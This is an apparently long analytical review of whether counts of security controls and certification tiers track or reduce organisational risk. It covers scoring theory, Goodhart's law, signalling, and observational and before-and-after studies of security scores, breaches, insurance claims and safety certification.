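Dawes argued that people are good at choosing what to look at and bad at combining what they see. In one study, expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the coded features did. An auditor's overall impression of a company could likewise be a worse guide to its risk than the sum of the auditor's findings. Anyone who wants to replace a count with expert judgment should therefore show that the judgment predicts better.

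Even if the defence holds, it only supports using a count to rank vendors. Correlations measure how well a score ranks people, which is what a university with a fixed number of places needs. A ranking likewise helps a retailer choose among five vendors, but to decide whether any of them is safe enough, the retailer needs an estimate of the risk itself.

### Does certification meet the conditions?

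Equal weights work when each item is related to the outcome in a known direction, whatever the values of the others, and when the items are not negatively correlated. The success of Dawes's sums also depended on grades and test scores being hard to fake, a condition he had little reason to discuss.

The first condition mostly holds, because experts write the requirements and few sensible safeguards increase risk. But a vendor that stores every conversation to satisfy a logging requirement, for example, creates another collection of personal data that somebody could steal.

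The plain count tracks the correct points score much more closely when firms that have one control tend to have the others. Suppose that half of all firms have each of the ten controls from the first example, one large and nine small. If firms adopt them independently, the count has a correlation of only 0.47 with the correct score. If well-run firms tend to adopt everything, so that any two controls have a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to 0.87. If firms on tight budgets give up one control to pay for another, so that any two have a correlation of −0.1, it falls to 0.16.

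A count can thus track risk well even when nine of the ten controls barely matter, because it reflects how well run a firm is. But checking only whether a firm has the control with the large effect works better, with a correlation of 0.99 when firms adopt controls independently and 0.98 when they tend to adopt everything.

The count should be least able to distinguish companies by risk among those that have already passed, which is the group buyers are looking at when they compare certified vendors by score. Dawes pointed out that studies of admitted students cover a narrow range of ability, and that the predictors tend to be negatively correlated in such a group. The same would happen above a pass mark based on points, because a company that narrowly passes without one important control must have made up the points elsewhere, so strengths in one area go with weaknesses in another.

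Attackers cause a more basic problem because they search for the gap in a system's controls. A student's good grades can make up for one bad exam, and nobody is trying to exploit that exam. Vendor A met 48 of 50 requirements but could not withstand hostile text, and its excellent training records do not protect it from an attacker who uses such text.

Companies also choose which items to satisfy. Suppose the large control costs 45,000 euros and each small one costs 5,000. A firm with 45,000 euros can buy the large control, scoring one point and reducing its risk to 8%, or nine small ones, scoring nine points and reducing its risk to 12.6%. A plain count rewards the second choice, even though it leaves more risk. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) models a general version of this problem, in which a person who wants a higher score puts almost the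 whole budget into a proxy that is easy to improve but has no effect on the outcome.

### Effort moves to what the scheme measures

Even if every requirement is useful, rewarding the measurable ones can do harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how people divide their effort when an employer can measure only some of their tasks. One of their examples is paying teachers based on pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested.

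Suppose the employer can measure the first of two tasks perfectly and the second not at all. The best rate of reward for the first task is then

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on the first and second tasks is worth to the employer. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs, is the amount of effort the worker drops on the second task for each extra unit on the first. Suppose an hour of documentation at an AI vendor is worth 1 and displaces half an hour of hostile testing, which is worth 3 an hour. The best reward for documentation is then 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5. A positive reward would leave the vendor's customers worse off, even though the documents are useful.

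The sign of the ratio matters most. If an up-to-date list of systems makes patching easier, rewarding the list also produces more patching, and the ratio is negative. Some easily checked requirements probably displace other security work and others support it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also described a home contractor whose punctuality can be measured but whose attention to detail cannot. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract pays a fixed sum, with no bonus for finishing on time. This result assumes that the contractor does a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, so it seems to argue against certification tiers only for vendors that would do reasonable security work without a badge. A vendor with a conscientious security team may do so, but one that would otherwise do nothing may well improve if a badge requires the basics.

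A scheme owner can also change what it measures. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, used the example of a teacher who grades a test and homework. Studying improves both grades, whereas cheating on the test or copying homework answers improves only one. Suppose an hour of studying adds two points to each grade, and an hour of either kind of cheating adds three points to one. A student then gains more by cheating if only the test counts (three points against two), but more by studying if both grades count equally (four against three).

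But if cheating added five points an hour, a student could spend half an hour on each kind of cheating and gain 2.5 points on both grades, which is more than an hour of studying adds to either. No rule that rewards higher grades could then make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that whenever this kind of substitution is impossible, a suitably weighted sum is enough to encourage the desired effort.

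Whether a count of controls tracks risk therefore depends on whether doing the work raises the score with less effort than faking it does. Adding up points is not the root of the problem. A real release review leaves evidence in the logs, in interviews with staff and in how the agent behaves under test, while a copied policy document satisfies only an assessor who asks for documents. Checking several kinds of evidence for the same control makes it harder to fake, though the scheme also costs more to run.

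### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later restated this as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this, all of which can affect a count of controls.

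A count of controls can misrepresent risk in four ways. First, even if nobody cheats, the company with the highest count probably has good controls but probably also had a lenient assessor, so its true quality is likely to be lower than its score suggests. Second, a relation between count and risk among companies that satisfy 10 to 40 requirements may not hold between 90 and 110, if the last 20 are mostly paperwork. Third, companies with written policies may have had fewer incidents because competent managers wrote them, and a regulator who makes every company write policies does not make its managers competent. Fourth, companies may deliberately look for the requirements that cost least to satisfy.

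The damage done by selecting on a measure depends on how its errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, modelled a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among top scorers shrinks very slowly as selection tightens. If very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, that correlation can fall to zero or turn negative. With such errors and an overall correlation of 0.9, they suggest that selecting fewer than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require an overall correlation of 0.99995.

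These numbers do not carry over directly to certification, because a count has a maximum, unlike the measure in the model. But the warning applies to any scheme in which a few companies have perfect paperwork and hardly any working safeguards, since those companies will end up in the top tier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the worst results when the chance of a huge error was greatest for the worst candidates. That pattern is plausible in certification, because the weakest vendors have the most to gain from exaggerating.

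A stronger reward makes the measure less informative, as Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, showed with a simple equation:

x = η + mβγ

The score x is what a company would have done anyway, η, plus gaming. The amount of gaming depends on how easy the score is to manipulate (m), how strongly decisions depend on it (β) and the company's talent for gaming (γ). If η and γ are independent and have equal variance, and m is 1, differences in η account for all the variation in scores when β is 0, 80% when β is 0.5 and half when β is 1.

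Frankel and Kartik concluded that a decision-maker should respond to the score less strongly than the data seem to justify. An insurer, for example, could offer certified companies a smaller discount than their claims record supports, which would give them less reason to game the score. A single insurer would find this hard to sustain, because a competitor could offer the full discount and win its customers.

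A scheme owner has more freedom because it sets the weights. Ball (2025), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, found that the most accurate score underweights some features, to discourage companies from distorting them, and overweights others. According to Ball, the discount should be larger for features that some companies can distort much more easily than others. The case for equal weights is therefore weakest where companies actively manage their scores.

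### A count can predict risk without lowering it

A measure that people deliberately work towards can still be informative. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined an employer who cannot observe how productive applicants are. In his example, education does not raise their productivity, but it costs the more productive group half as much as the less productive group. At a suitable education threshold, only the more productive group finds education worthwhile, so the employer can tell the two groups apart perfectly.

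The same can happen with certificates. Suppose a certificate is worth 60,000 euros a year in extra sales, and none of its requirements affects risk. A careful vendor, which keeps good records anyway, can satisfy each requirement for 1,000 euros, while a careless one has to spend 2,000. If the certificate has 40 requirements, the careful vendor pays 40,000 euros and gains 20,000. The careless vendor would pay 80,000 and lose 20,000, so it does not apply. This could explain why, among the 200 vendors in the earlier example, the top tier was safer even though reaching it made no vendor safer.

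Adding requirements does not necessarily sort vendors better. With 55 requirements instead of 40, the same vendors would apply, and each would pay 15,000 euros more. Spence made this point about education, where a higher threshold within the workable range improves the sorting "not one bit".

The sorting is also fragile. If the certificate becomes worth 100,000 euros because every retailer starts to demand it, the careless vendor can pay 80,000 and still profit. If a consultant sells ready-made documents that cut the careless vendor's cost to 1,000 euros per requirement, the vendor will apply even at the old reward. In both cases every vendor has the certificate, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Spence showed that a prerequisite everyone meets can persist indefinitely, because any individual who drops it looks worse than the rest.

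Under pure signalling, earning the certificate doesn't change a company's own risk. Comparing a company's risk before and after certification can therefore show whether certification reduces risk or only signals it, which a snapshot of many companies cannot show.

### Three predictions

Companies with higher control counts should have somewhat fewer incidents on average, because well-run companies satisfy more requirements and some of the requirements work. The relation should be weak, because controls differ in how much they reduce risk, leave some routes to an incident uncovered, and can fail together. It should be weaker still among companies that have already passed the same scheme. A strong relation in such a group, after allowing for size and exposure to attack, would be evidence that counts track risk better than this theory predicts.

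A few controls should account for most of the reduction in risk. In data on individual requirements, a short list should then predict incidents about as well as the full count, and many of the other items should add almost nothing. If the effects were instead roughly equal across the list, that would support giving every control the same weight, as a count does. The short list may differ between a hospital and a software company because they face different routes of attack.

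The link between the count and risk should also weaken once buyers, insurers or regulators reward the count. Scores from confidential self-assessments should predict incidents better than scores that companies submit to win contracts, and scores from before a reward was introduced should predict them better than later scores. Scores should cluster just above each threshold, since further points add costs but no benefit. The link should weaken most slowly where a requirement is easier to meet than to fake.

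## Observational studies: scores, vulnerabilities, breaches and insurance claims

Testing these predictions takes data on both controls and harm, and the data on harm are poor. According to the Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs*, US cybersecurity policy lacks reliable outcome metrics for showing which interventions work. Nearly all existing studies are observational, comparing companies or programmers who chose more safeguards with those who chose fewer. Such comparisons can show whether a count predicts risk, but they are much weaker evidence that raising the count lowers risk.

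### What the reviews found

The simplest comparisons often make security look harmful. *SoK* (Woods and Böhme, 2021), a review of empirical research on cyber risk, shows that simple statistics can link higher security spending, or even installing updates, to more frequent compromise. As in the earlier example of vendors whose agents handle payments, the companies most exposed to attack also tend to spend the most on defence. Once studies account for threat and exposure, indicators of security help explain who gets compromised, especially when several are used together. In *Quantifying Cyber Risk*, Böhme (2021) told a research seminar that exposure still explains more of the variation than preventive security does.

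*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) collected 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from academia, and extracted 128 variables with an estimate of how each relates to security outcomes. One of the studies, by Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2017), covered web hosting companies. A host's size, measured by the number of internet addresses and domains it managed, explained 71% of the variation in abuse on its network, such as phishing sites. Tens of security indicators explained only another 3%, or about a tenth of what size left unexplained. A ranking of hosts by raw abuse figures would therefore mostly reflect their size.

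Two measures ranked highest most consistently across the 18 studies. The first is reducing the attack surface (the parts of a system that outsiders can reach), for example by closing unneeded network ports. Vendor B did something similar when it kept its agent from accessing customer records. The second is installing security patches quickly.

Woods and Seymour concluded that how a company implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. This is a problem for counts, which mostly record whether a control is present. A company that patches within two days and one that takes two months can both truthfully report a patching process. A count may also miss symbolic adoption, in which a company meets a requirement on paper without changing its daily practice. Requirements with a deadline, like those in the Essential Eight, capture some of these differences in implementation.

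Woods and Seymour both worked at Coalition, a cyber insurer whose claims report is among the 18 studies. They were aware of the problem of commercial bias, and were somewhat reassured that the measures they ranked highest are hard to sell as products.

### Scores for open-source software

Open-source software offers much larger samples than surveys of companies. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) runs Scorecard, a tool that inspects projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Scorecard rates a project from 0 to 10 on each of 18 practices, such as reviewing code before merging it, and computes a weighted average. The weights range from 2.5 for low-risk items to 10 for critical ones. This average resembles a CMMC Level 2 score, except that no practice is compulsory.

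*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) compared these totals with the number of vulnerabilities that outsiders had reported in 2,422 packages, which are reusable pieces of software. Packages with higher totals had more reported vulnerabilities, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Each additional point was associated with 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities, although the total explained only about 4% of the variation.

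Popularity is the obvious confounder. Packages in the sample averaged 427 direct dependents and 72 million downloads in a year. The more people use a package, the more people look for flaws in it, and popular projects probably also have more resources for better practices. Every package in the sample also had at least one reported vulnerability, so the study could not show whether packages with high totals are more likely to have none.

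Zahan and colleagues also tested the practices individually. The best of their four models explained 12% of the variation in the number of vulnerabilities, and one predicted worse than a simple average would have. They singled out four practices as the most important and recommended them as ways to reduce vulnerabilities: keeping the project maintained, reviewing code, protecting the main branches from unapproved changes, and publishing a security policy. But the ranking shows only which practices helped to predict the number of vulnerabilities, and a practice can rank highly because projects that follow it have more vulnerabilities.

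A follow-up with a far larger sample reversed the main result, finding that packages with higher total scores had fewer vulnerabilities. *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) examined 146,951 packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and adjusted for each project's age, size, contributors, downloads and dependencies (the other packages it uses). It counted only vulnerabilities that were open at the time, including those in dependencies, whereas the earlier study had compared a package's current score with its whole history of vulnerabilities.

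The size of the effect is unclear. Zahan and Williams interpreted their coefficient of −1.4 as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities per point, but their model uses logarithms, so the coefficient would normally mean about 75% fewer.

A more serious problem is that Zahan and Williams took their outcome from one of Scorecard's 18 items, the absence of unfixed vulnerabilities, and the total score appears to include that item. If it does, a package with ten or more open vulnerabilities loses about one point for them under Scorecard's weights, which is a lot in a sample where 90% of packages score 3.6 or less. Part of the relation between score and vulnerabilities would then result from how the score is calculated.

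The analysis of individual practices avoids this problem by leaving out the vulnerability item. The remaining twelve practices explained 38% of the variation in open vulnerabilities, and nearly all of their predictive value came from five: code review, maintenance, branch protection, a licence, and pinned dependencies (fixing the exact versions of other packages). When Zahan and Williams matched similar projects, four of the five were associated with fewer vulnerabilities. Code review was associated with more, which they attributed to reviewers finding flaws that would otherwise stay hidden. A licence file can't stop an attacker, so its presence among the five suggests that some of these items predict risk mainly because well-run projects have them.

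Results for the speed of repairs were less favourable. In the matched comparison, packages with above-median totals took about 75 days longer to replace dependencies with known vulnerabilities, against an average of 1,085 days. The regression on the same data had associated higher totals with faster replacement. Only 15% of the packages had usable data on this outcome, so both results are weak evidence.

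### Levels for aircraft software

DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, has levels that are closer to formal tiers. Developers assess how serious the effects of a failure would be, and software whose failure would be more serious is assigned a higher level and must meet more objectives. Comparing faults in code built to Levels A and B, the two highest, could in principle show what effect Level A's extra objectives have.

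In *Thorough Test Suite?*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, an engineer described taking part in a large check of such code. Lloyd's Register and Aerosystems had examined an aircraft's Level A and Level B software using static analysis, which looks for faults in code without running it. The worst C program had 500 anomalies per thousand lines. However, most of the software had not been through the full verification process of DO-178B, the previous version of the standard. The anomalies are therefore little evidence of what that process achieves, because a program's level determines what its developers have to do, and they may not have done it yet.

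Finishing the process does not remove every fault either. *Experience with static analysis* (Stroud, 2026) describes the kinds of issues that static analysis finds in safety-critical systems already certified to a high level of safety integrity. A fair comparison of two levels would need code that had completed the process at each, and would have to allow for differences between the programs, since the level depends on what the software does.

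### How better detection and disclosure can reverse the sign

Code review raises the number of known vulnerabilities by finding them, and the same thing happens with breaches. A study that relies on companies' own reports observes

reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose a careful company has a 10% chance of a breach each year, detects 90% of breaches and discloses 80% of those it detects. Its chance of reporting a breach is 7.2%. A careless company has a 20% chance of a breach, but detects only 30% and discloses half of those, so its chance of reporting one is 3%. The careful company has half the risk of a breach but is more than twice as likely to report one. Someone who compared reported breaches across many such pairs would wrongly conclude that security controls cause breaches.

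S&P Global (2026) scored the information security of 11,765 public companies in 62 industries from 0 to 100. Companies that disclosed at least one breach had higher average scores than companies that reported having had none, and companies that disclosed nothing about breaches had the lowest. The gap between the first two groups appeared in every sector except consumer staples, consumer discretionary and real estate.

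The score also depends on what companies publish about their safeguards, and a company that publishes nothing relevant gets zero. An open company therefore tends to have both a higher score and more known breaches, whatever its actual risk. S&P Global cautioned that the link between scores and breaches is a correlation and may reflect regulation or reporting habits. Only 17% of the companies had mechanisms for staff to raise early warnings, so a report of no breaches may sometimes mean that nobody noticed one. A retailer that rejected every vendor with a disclosed breach would favour vendors that detect or disclose less.

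Earlier research cited in *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?* (Adams and Moore, 2025) found that the link between companies' cybersecurity risk disclosures and later incidents weakened after the US securities regulator issued guidance on the subject in 2011. This fits the prediction that a measure becomes less informative once companies come under pressure to produce it, although it concerns descriptions of risk and not counts of controls. Adams and Moore themselves analysed 7,681 cybersecurity statements in the annual filings of 61 US public companies that had suffered ransomware attacks. Because all 61 were victims, the sample cannot show whether better disclosures go with fewer attacks.

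Researchers can avoid part of the problem by choosing outcomes that don't depend on the victim's vigilance. Outsiders can observe spam or phishing that comes from a company's network whether or not the company has noticed. Insurance claims involve a loss, which is harder to overlook than an intrusion, but they exist only for companies that bought insurance and decided to claim.

### Surveys of firms in Israel and Canada

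Timing can also reverse the sign of the correlation between security and breaches, because companies buy security after an attack. Gandal, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, cite two studies of US hospitals. Angst and colleagues (2017) found that hospitals with more security investment had more breaches. Kwon and Johnson (2014) separated investment made before a breach from investment made afterwards, and found that the earlier investment was associated with a lower chance of a later breach.

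Gandal and colleagues studied 993 Israeli firms that answered an official survey in 2020 and 2021. On average, the firms had 15 of the 20 security controls covered by the survey, and 46% reported handling a cyberattack in the previous twelve months. In an ordinary regression that adjusted for revenue, staff numbers, industry and use of cloud services, each additional control was associated with a *higher* chance of reporting an attack, by 2.3 percentage points.

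To get round the timing problem, Gandal and colleagues used an instrument, a variable that affects how many controls a firm has but has no other connection with its incidents. Their instrument was whether the firm had fully implemented guidance that Israel's cyber agency had published in June 2017, well before the period in question. With this method, each additional control lowered the chance of an incident by 4.7 percentage points. For a large, exposed firm, having 18 controls instead of 13 lowered the chance from 81% to 58%.

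The raw figures for six basic precautions show how the sign can change. The precautions are strong passwords, up-to-date systems, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software the manufacturer still supports, and encryption.

| Share of firms that handled an incident | Guidance fully implemented | Guidance partly or not implemented |
|---|---|---|
| All six basic precautions | 47% | 65% |
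| Not all six | 38% | 41% |

In both columns, firms with all six precautions had more incidents. But among these firms, those that had implemented the guidance had far fewer. Gandal and colleagues suggest that the firms that followed the guidance tended to adopt their controls early, while many of the others adopted theirs after an attack.

This is the best evidence in the group that a higher count lowers risk, but it is not strong. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of one control runs from about −10 to +1 percentage points, which includes zero. The outcome covers failed attacks as well as successful ones, and only about a tenth of the firms that had handled an incident reported any harm.

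The validity of the instrument is also debatable. Gandal and colleagues interpret full implementation as a sign of vigilance and assume that vigilance lowers incidents only by leading firms to adopt controls. But a vigilant firm probably also configures its controls better and reacts faster, and the estimate would wrongly include those benefits in the effect of the number of controls. Some firms may also have implemented the guidance after an attack, which Gandal and colleagues expected to make their estimate too small. These opposite errors may partly cancel out, but the data don't show which is larger.

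A larger survey produced less encouraging results. Jasiak, MacKenzie and Tuvaandorj (2025), in *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security*, analysed 8,377 Canadian firms. After weighting, about 18% of firms had reported an incident in 2021. The study examined whether incidents were related to ten types of protective technology, from anti-malware software to access controls, and to training, policies, risk assessments and certification. None of the ten technologies had a statistically significant relation with incidents. The estimated differences in the incident rate ranged from 3.4 percentage points lower to 3.8 points higher.

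Characteristics that a firm can't easily change predicted incidents better. Large firms were 5.7 percentage points more likely to report an incident than small ones, and firms in mining, utilities and construction were 11.9 points more likely than professional services firms. Firms that stored confidential data in the cloud were 6.7 points more likely to report an incident than those that didn't.

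These results do not show that controls are useless. Jasiak and colleagues estimated the effect of each measure with the others held constant, which is difficult when firms tend to adopt several together, and they did not test the total number. The timing problem also remains. The estimate for certification was an increase of 1.4 points in incidents, but the margin of error includes both a three-point reduction and a six-point increase. A three-point reduction would be worthwhile, given the average of 18%.

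### Figures from insurers, vendors and scheme owners

Insurers and brokers have records of actual losses, which academics rarely see. In 2023, the broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims. Woods and Seymour report its results as ratios, where a higher number means a greater reduction in claims. Companies that hardened their systems, for example, were 5.58 times less likely to claim. These are six of the controls:

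| Control | Reported ratio |
|---|---|
| Hardening of systems | 5.58 |
| Management of privileged accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of laptops, servers and other endpoints | 2.23 |
| Cybersecurity training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

For each control, the study compares companies that said they had it with companies that said they did not, without adjusting for other differences between the two groups. The companies filled in the questionnaire themselves, and a company that wants cheaper insurance has a reason to overstate its controls. Marsh McLennan also gains if clients adopt controls that make them easier to insure, although this gives it no obvious reason to prefer one control to another.

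The ratios cannot all be separate effects. If the six controls worked independently and each ratio measured what its control does, a company with all six would be 144 times less likely to claim than a company with none, which is hardly believable. Companies that harden their systems probably also train their staff and filter their email, so the same difference in general quality affects every row.

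Multi-factor authentication has the lowest ratio in the table, yet a study of Microsoft accounts found that it cut the risk of compromise by 99%. The outcomes differ because the Microsoft study followed accounts and the other study followed companies. A company may protect most of its accounts but leave an old system without the second factor, and an intruder needs only one way in. Insurers' demands may also have led careless companies to say they use it, which would make the answer less informative. Microsoft was assessing a feature of its own product.

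A control can also be a sign of something else about a company. Arete and Cyentia (2022) found that 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without. Multi-factor authentication adds a login step, which does not help a company restore its files. Woods and Seymour suggested that companies that use it are more mature in general and therefore recover better.

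Such and colleagues (2019) used a simulation to test Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme of basic controls. They invented four companies and drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from a list of ten thousand. Of the 137 that could have affected the companies, the scheme's controls fully or partly mitigated 98.5%. The simulation compared the same imaginary companies with and without the controls, which rules out selection bias. But it assumed that companies install patches promptly, and it drew vulnerabilities at random, whereas attackers exploit only about 5% of them and choose the ones that give the best return.

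Claims rates among certificate holders would be better evidence because they reflect real attacks. They would still need careful comparison, since firms that apply for a certificate may already have been safer, and both the insurer and the scheme owner benefit from a favourable figure.

A breach rate that a scheme owner publishes for its own customers is also hard to interpret without a comparable group. Suppose 1% of certified companies report a breach in a year. That is far below the 46% of Israeli firms that had handled an attack, but well above the 0.12% claims frequency that the insurer At-Bay reported for all organisations in one analysis. These figures rest on different definitions, so a scheme owner could make almost any rate look good by choosing what to compare it with. A useful comparison would use uncertified companies of similar size and industry, with the same definition of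 a breach and the same duty to report. It would also have to cover the same systems, because a breach outside the certificate's scope may not count against the scheme.

### Direction, steps and short lists

The answer to whether more controls go with less harm depends largely on what a study adjusts for.

| Study | Measure of security | Measure of harm | Does more security go with less harm? | Main doubt |
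|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zahan and colleagues | Scorecard total | Vulnerabilities ever reported | No | Popular packages attract more scrutiny |
| Zahan and Williams | Scorecard total | Open vulnerabilities | Yes | The total appears to include the outcome |
| S&P Global | Score based on disclosures | Disclosed breaches | No | Openness raises both |
| Gandal and colleagues, ordinary regression | Number of controls | Attacks handled | No | Firms add controls after attacks |
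| Gandal and colleagues, with instrument | Number of controls | Attacks handled | Yes | Vigilance may lower risk in other ways |
| Jasiak and colleagues | Individual measures | Reported incidents | No clear relation | Measures overlap, and their timing is unknown |
| Marsh McLennan | Individual controls | Insurance claims | Yes | No adjustment for other differences |

Three studies that used a total found more harm with more security. For two of them, a later study or a second analysis addressed an obvious bias and found less harm with more security. It therefore seems more likely than not that higher counts go with somewhat lower risk among otherwise similar organisations. How much lower is uncertain, and a buyer who compares vendors without allowing for size and exposure may well see no relation, or see higher counts go with higher risk.

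There is hardly any evidence on whether risk falls with each increase in a score or control count. Zahan and Williams found that average vulnerabilities declined across bands of Scorecard totals, but they did not adjust those averages for project characteristics, and the overlapping item affects them too. Their matched comparison only separated packages above the median from those below it. Gandal and colleagues assumed that every control has the same effect. Their estimate implies that going from no controls to all 20 would lower the chance of an incident by 94 percentage points, which is impossible for a firm that starts at 46%. The effect must level off at some point or be smaller than estimated, and the data cannot show where a useful threshold would be. None of these studies tests whether a company with 105 satisfied requirements is safer than one with 95.

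There is better evidence that a few controls account for most of the effect. Five of twelve practices had nearly all the predictive value for packages, and patching and a smaller attack surface repeatedly ranked highest across studies. The Israeli survey, however, can't show whether the six basic precautions or the other 14 controls made the difference. Adopting all six basics lowered the estimated chance of an incident for the riskiest firms from 80% to 42%, a larger drop than going from 13 controls to 18 did. But both estimates come from the same difference of about 5.8 percentage points between firms that had fully implemented the guidance and the rest. Dividing it by the 1.24 extra controls these firms had gives 4.7 points per control. The share of firms with all six basics was also 15.4 percentage points higher in this group, and dividing by that gives 38 points for the set.

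A short list is not always the best predictor, either. The ratings firm BitSight and Marsh McLennan studied insurance claims and found that patching speed was the second-strongest predictor, behind BitSight's overall score, which includes patching. Such a composite score is enough for an insurer, but a company with a limited budget would learn more from the patching result.

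## Before-and-after comparisons of ISO-certified organisations

The surveys of Israeli and Canadian firms did not show whether firms adopted their controls before or after an attack. Certificates are dated, so researchers can compare an organisation's record before and after certification. If they also follow similar organisations that never applied, they can estimate how much of the difference is due to the certificate rather than to the kind of organisation that seeks one.

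The most informative studies concern workplace safety and environmental rules, because governments keep records on individual workplaces. In information security, which is closer to AI, researchers have mostly measured share prices.

### How the comparison works

Suppose a group of factories has 8 injuries a year per 100 workers before certification and 6 afterwards, while similar factories without a certificate go from 10 to 9. A buyer who sees only the later figures might credit the certificate with preventing three injuries. But a gap of two existed before any factory had a certificate. Researchers call this earlier gap the selection effect and the extra improvement after certification the treatment effect, terms that the certification body LRQA explains in *The Future in Focus*. The usual way to estimate the treatment effect is called difference-in-differences:

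treatment effect = change at certified sites − change at similar uncertified sites = (6 − 8) − (9 − 10) = −1

The certificate prevents one injury per 100 workers, not the three that the buyer assumed. The other two are relevant to a buyer choosing a supplier but not to a company deciding whether to apply for certification.

The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if no factory had sought certification. But a new manager may buy safer machines and apply for a certificate in the same year, so the effect of the machines is counted as an effect of certification. A company may apply after an unusually bad year, when its injuries would have fallen anyway. It may also make its improvements while preparing for the audit, so that an effect of certification looks as if safer companies were simply more likely to apply. Matching certified factories with uncertified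 ones that have similar injury records helps correct for the bad year, but not for the new manager or the early improvements.

### Workplace injuries

OHSAS 18001, the basis for the newer ISO 45001, is a standard for managing workplace health and safety. It requires certain processes and procedures but sets no maximum injury rate.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined 1995–2016 records from some of the world's largest certification bodies with official injury data for individual US workplaces. They found that the standard attracted workplaces with fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Certification then reduced injury and illness cases by an estimated 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by an estimated 24%. The researchers used difference-in-differences and matched workplaces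 by their estimated chance of seeking certification.

If the estimate is right, a workplace that would have had ten cases has eight, which is a substantial benefit for a standard that mostly prescribes procedures. BSI, which both publishes standards and certifies companies, says the study included roughly 300 certified workplaces. It greatly overstates the findings when it describes the research as conclusive proof that such a standard benefits the "growth and development of an organisation as a whole". The estimates concern injuries and illnesses, and an observational study of this size cannot settle even the standard's effect on those.

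A larger Danish study found the selection effect but no treatment effect. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) used national registers for 2010 to 2018 to compare 805 workplaces that adopted a certified safety management system with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14% lower two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after. The study also found no decrease in reportable accidents overall.

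If the errors in the two Danish estimates are independent, the adopters' relative risk could have fallen or risen by up to about 18%. This range narrowly excludes the American estimate of 20%, but that estimate has its own margin of error, and the two studies counted different kinds of injury.

Dyreborg and colleagues suggest that the early gap may exist because safer workplaces are more likely to seek certification, or because the adopters improved while preparing for it. Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen (2026) report in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* that a firm needs 6 to 18 months to get an information security certificate. If a safety certificate takes about as long, two years would be a long time to prepare, and selection probably explains most of the 14% gap.

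Danish policy could also have hidden a benefit of certification. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters* (Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues, 2022), a survey by largely the same researchers, mentions that certified workplaces were exempt from visits by the labour inspectorate. The accident study therefore compared certified workplaces that were exempt from inspection with uncertified ones that could expect it. An unchanged gap may mean that certification has no effect, or that it reduces accidents about as much as the inspections it replaced.

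As with breaches, changes in reporting can distort both studies. A new safety management system may lead a company to record more minor injuries, while a company worried about keeping its certificate may leave some out. Severe accidents are harder to overlook or conceal, so the Danish measure is probably more reliable.

Other research on safety certificates doesn't settle the disagreement. According to Madsen and colleagues, a 2007 review found 13 original studies, judged only one to be of high quality, and made no recommendation for or against safety management systems. Among the later studies they cite, a study of 211 US manufacturers found relatively fewer safety violations among certificate holders, while a large Spanish study found no difference in accident rates.

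Some of the disagreement may reflect differences in the type of work. In *Analysis of the relationship between the adoption of the OHSAS 18001*, Lafuente and Abad distinguish between systematic and project-based operations. Madsen and colleagues report that Lafuente and Abad found a greater effect on accidents in manufacturing than on construction sites or in offices. This is plausible because a factory repeats the same operations every day, so a good written routine stays useful, whereas each building site is different. An AI vendor that changes its agent every month may be more like the building site.

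### Company survival and legal compliance

ISO 9001, the quality management standard, is less directly linked to harm. Levine and Toffel (2010) studied its effects on employees and employers in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. After adopting the standard, companies were far less likely to go out of business than matched companies that had not adopted it.

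Better management may well help a company survive, but a company close to bankruptcy is also unlikely to pay for a certificate. Matching corrects for this only if the financial trouble shows in the data used for matching. The difference in survival also complicates injury comparisons, because researchers can follow injuries only at companies that still exist. If the companies that closed were more dangerous, the surviving non-adopters would look safer than the original group, and the benefit of certification would look smaller than it was.

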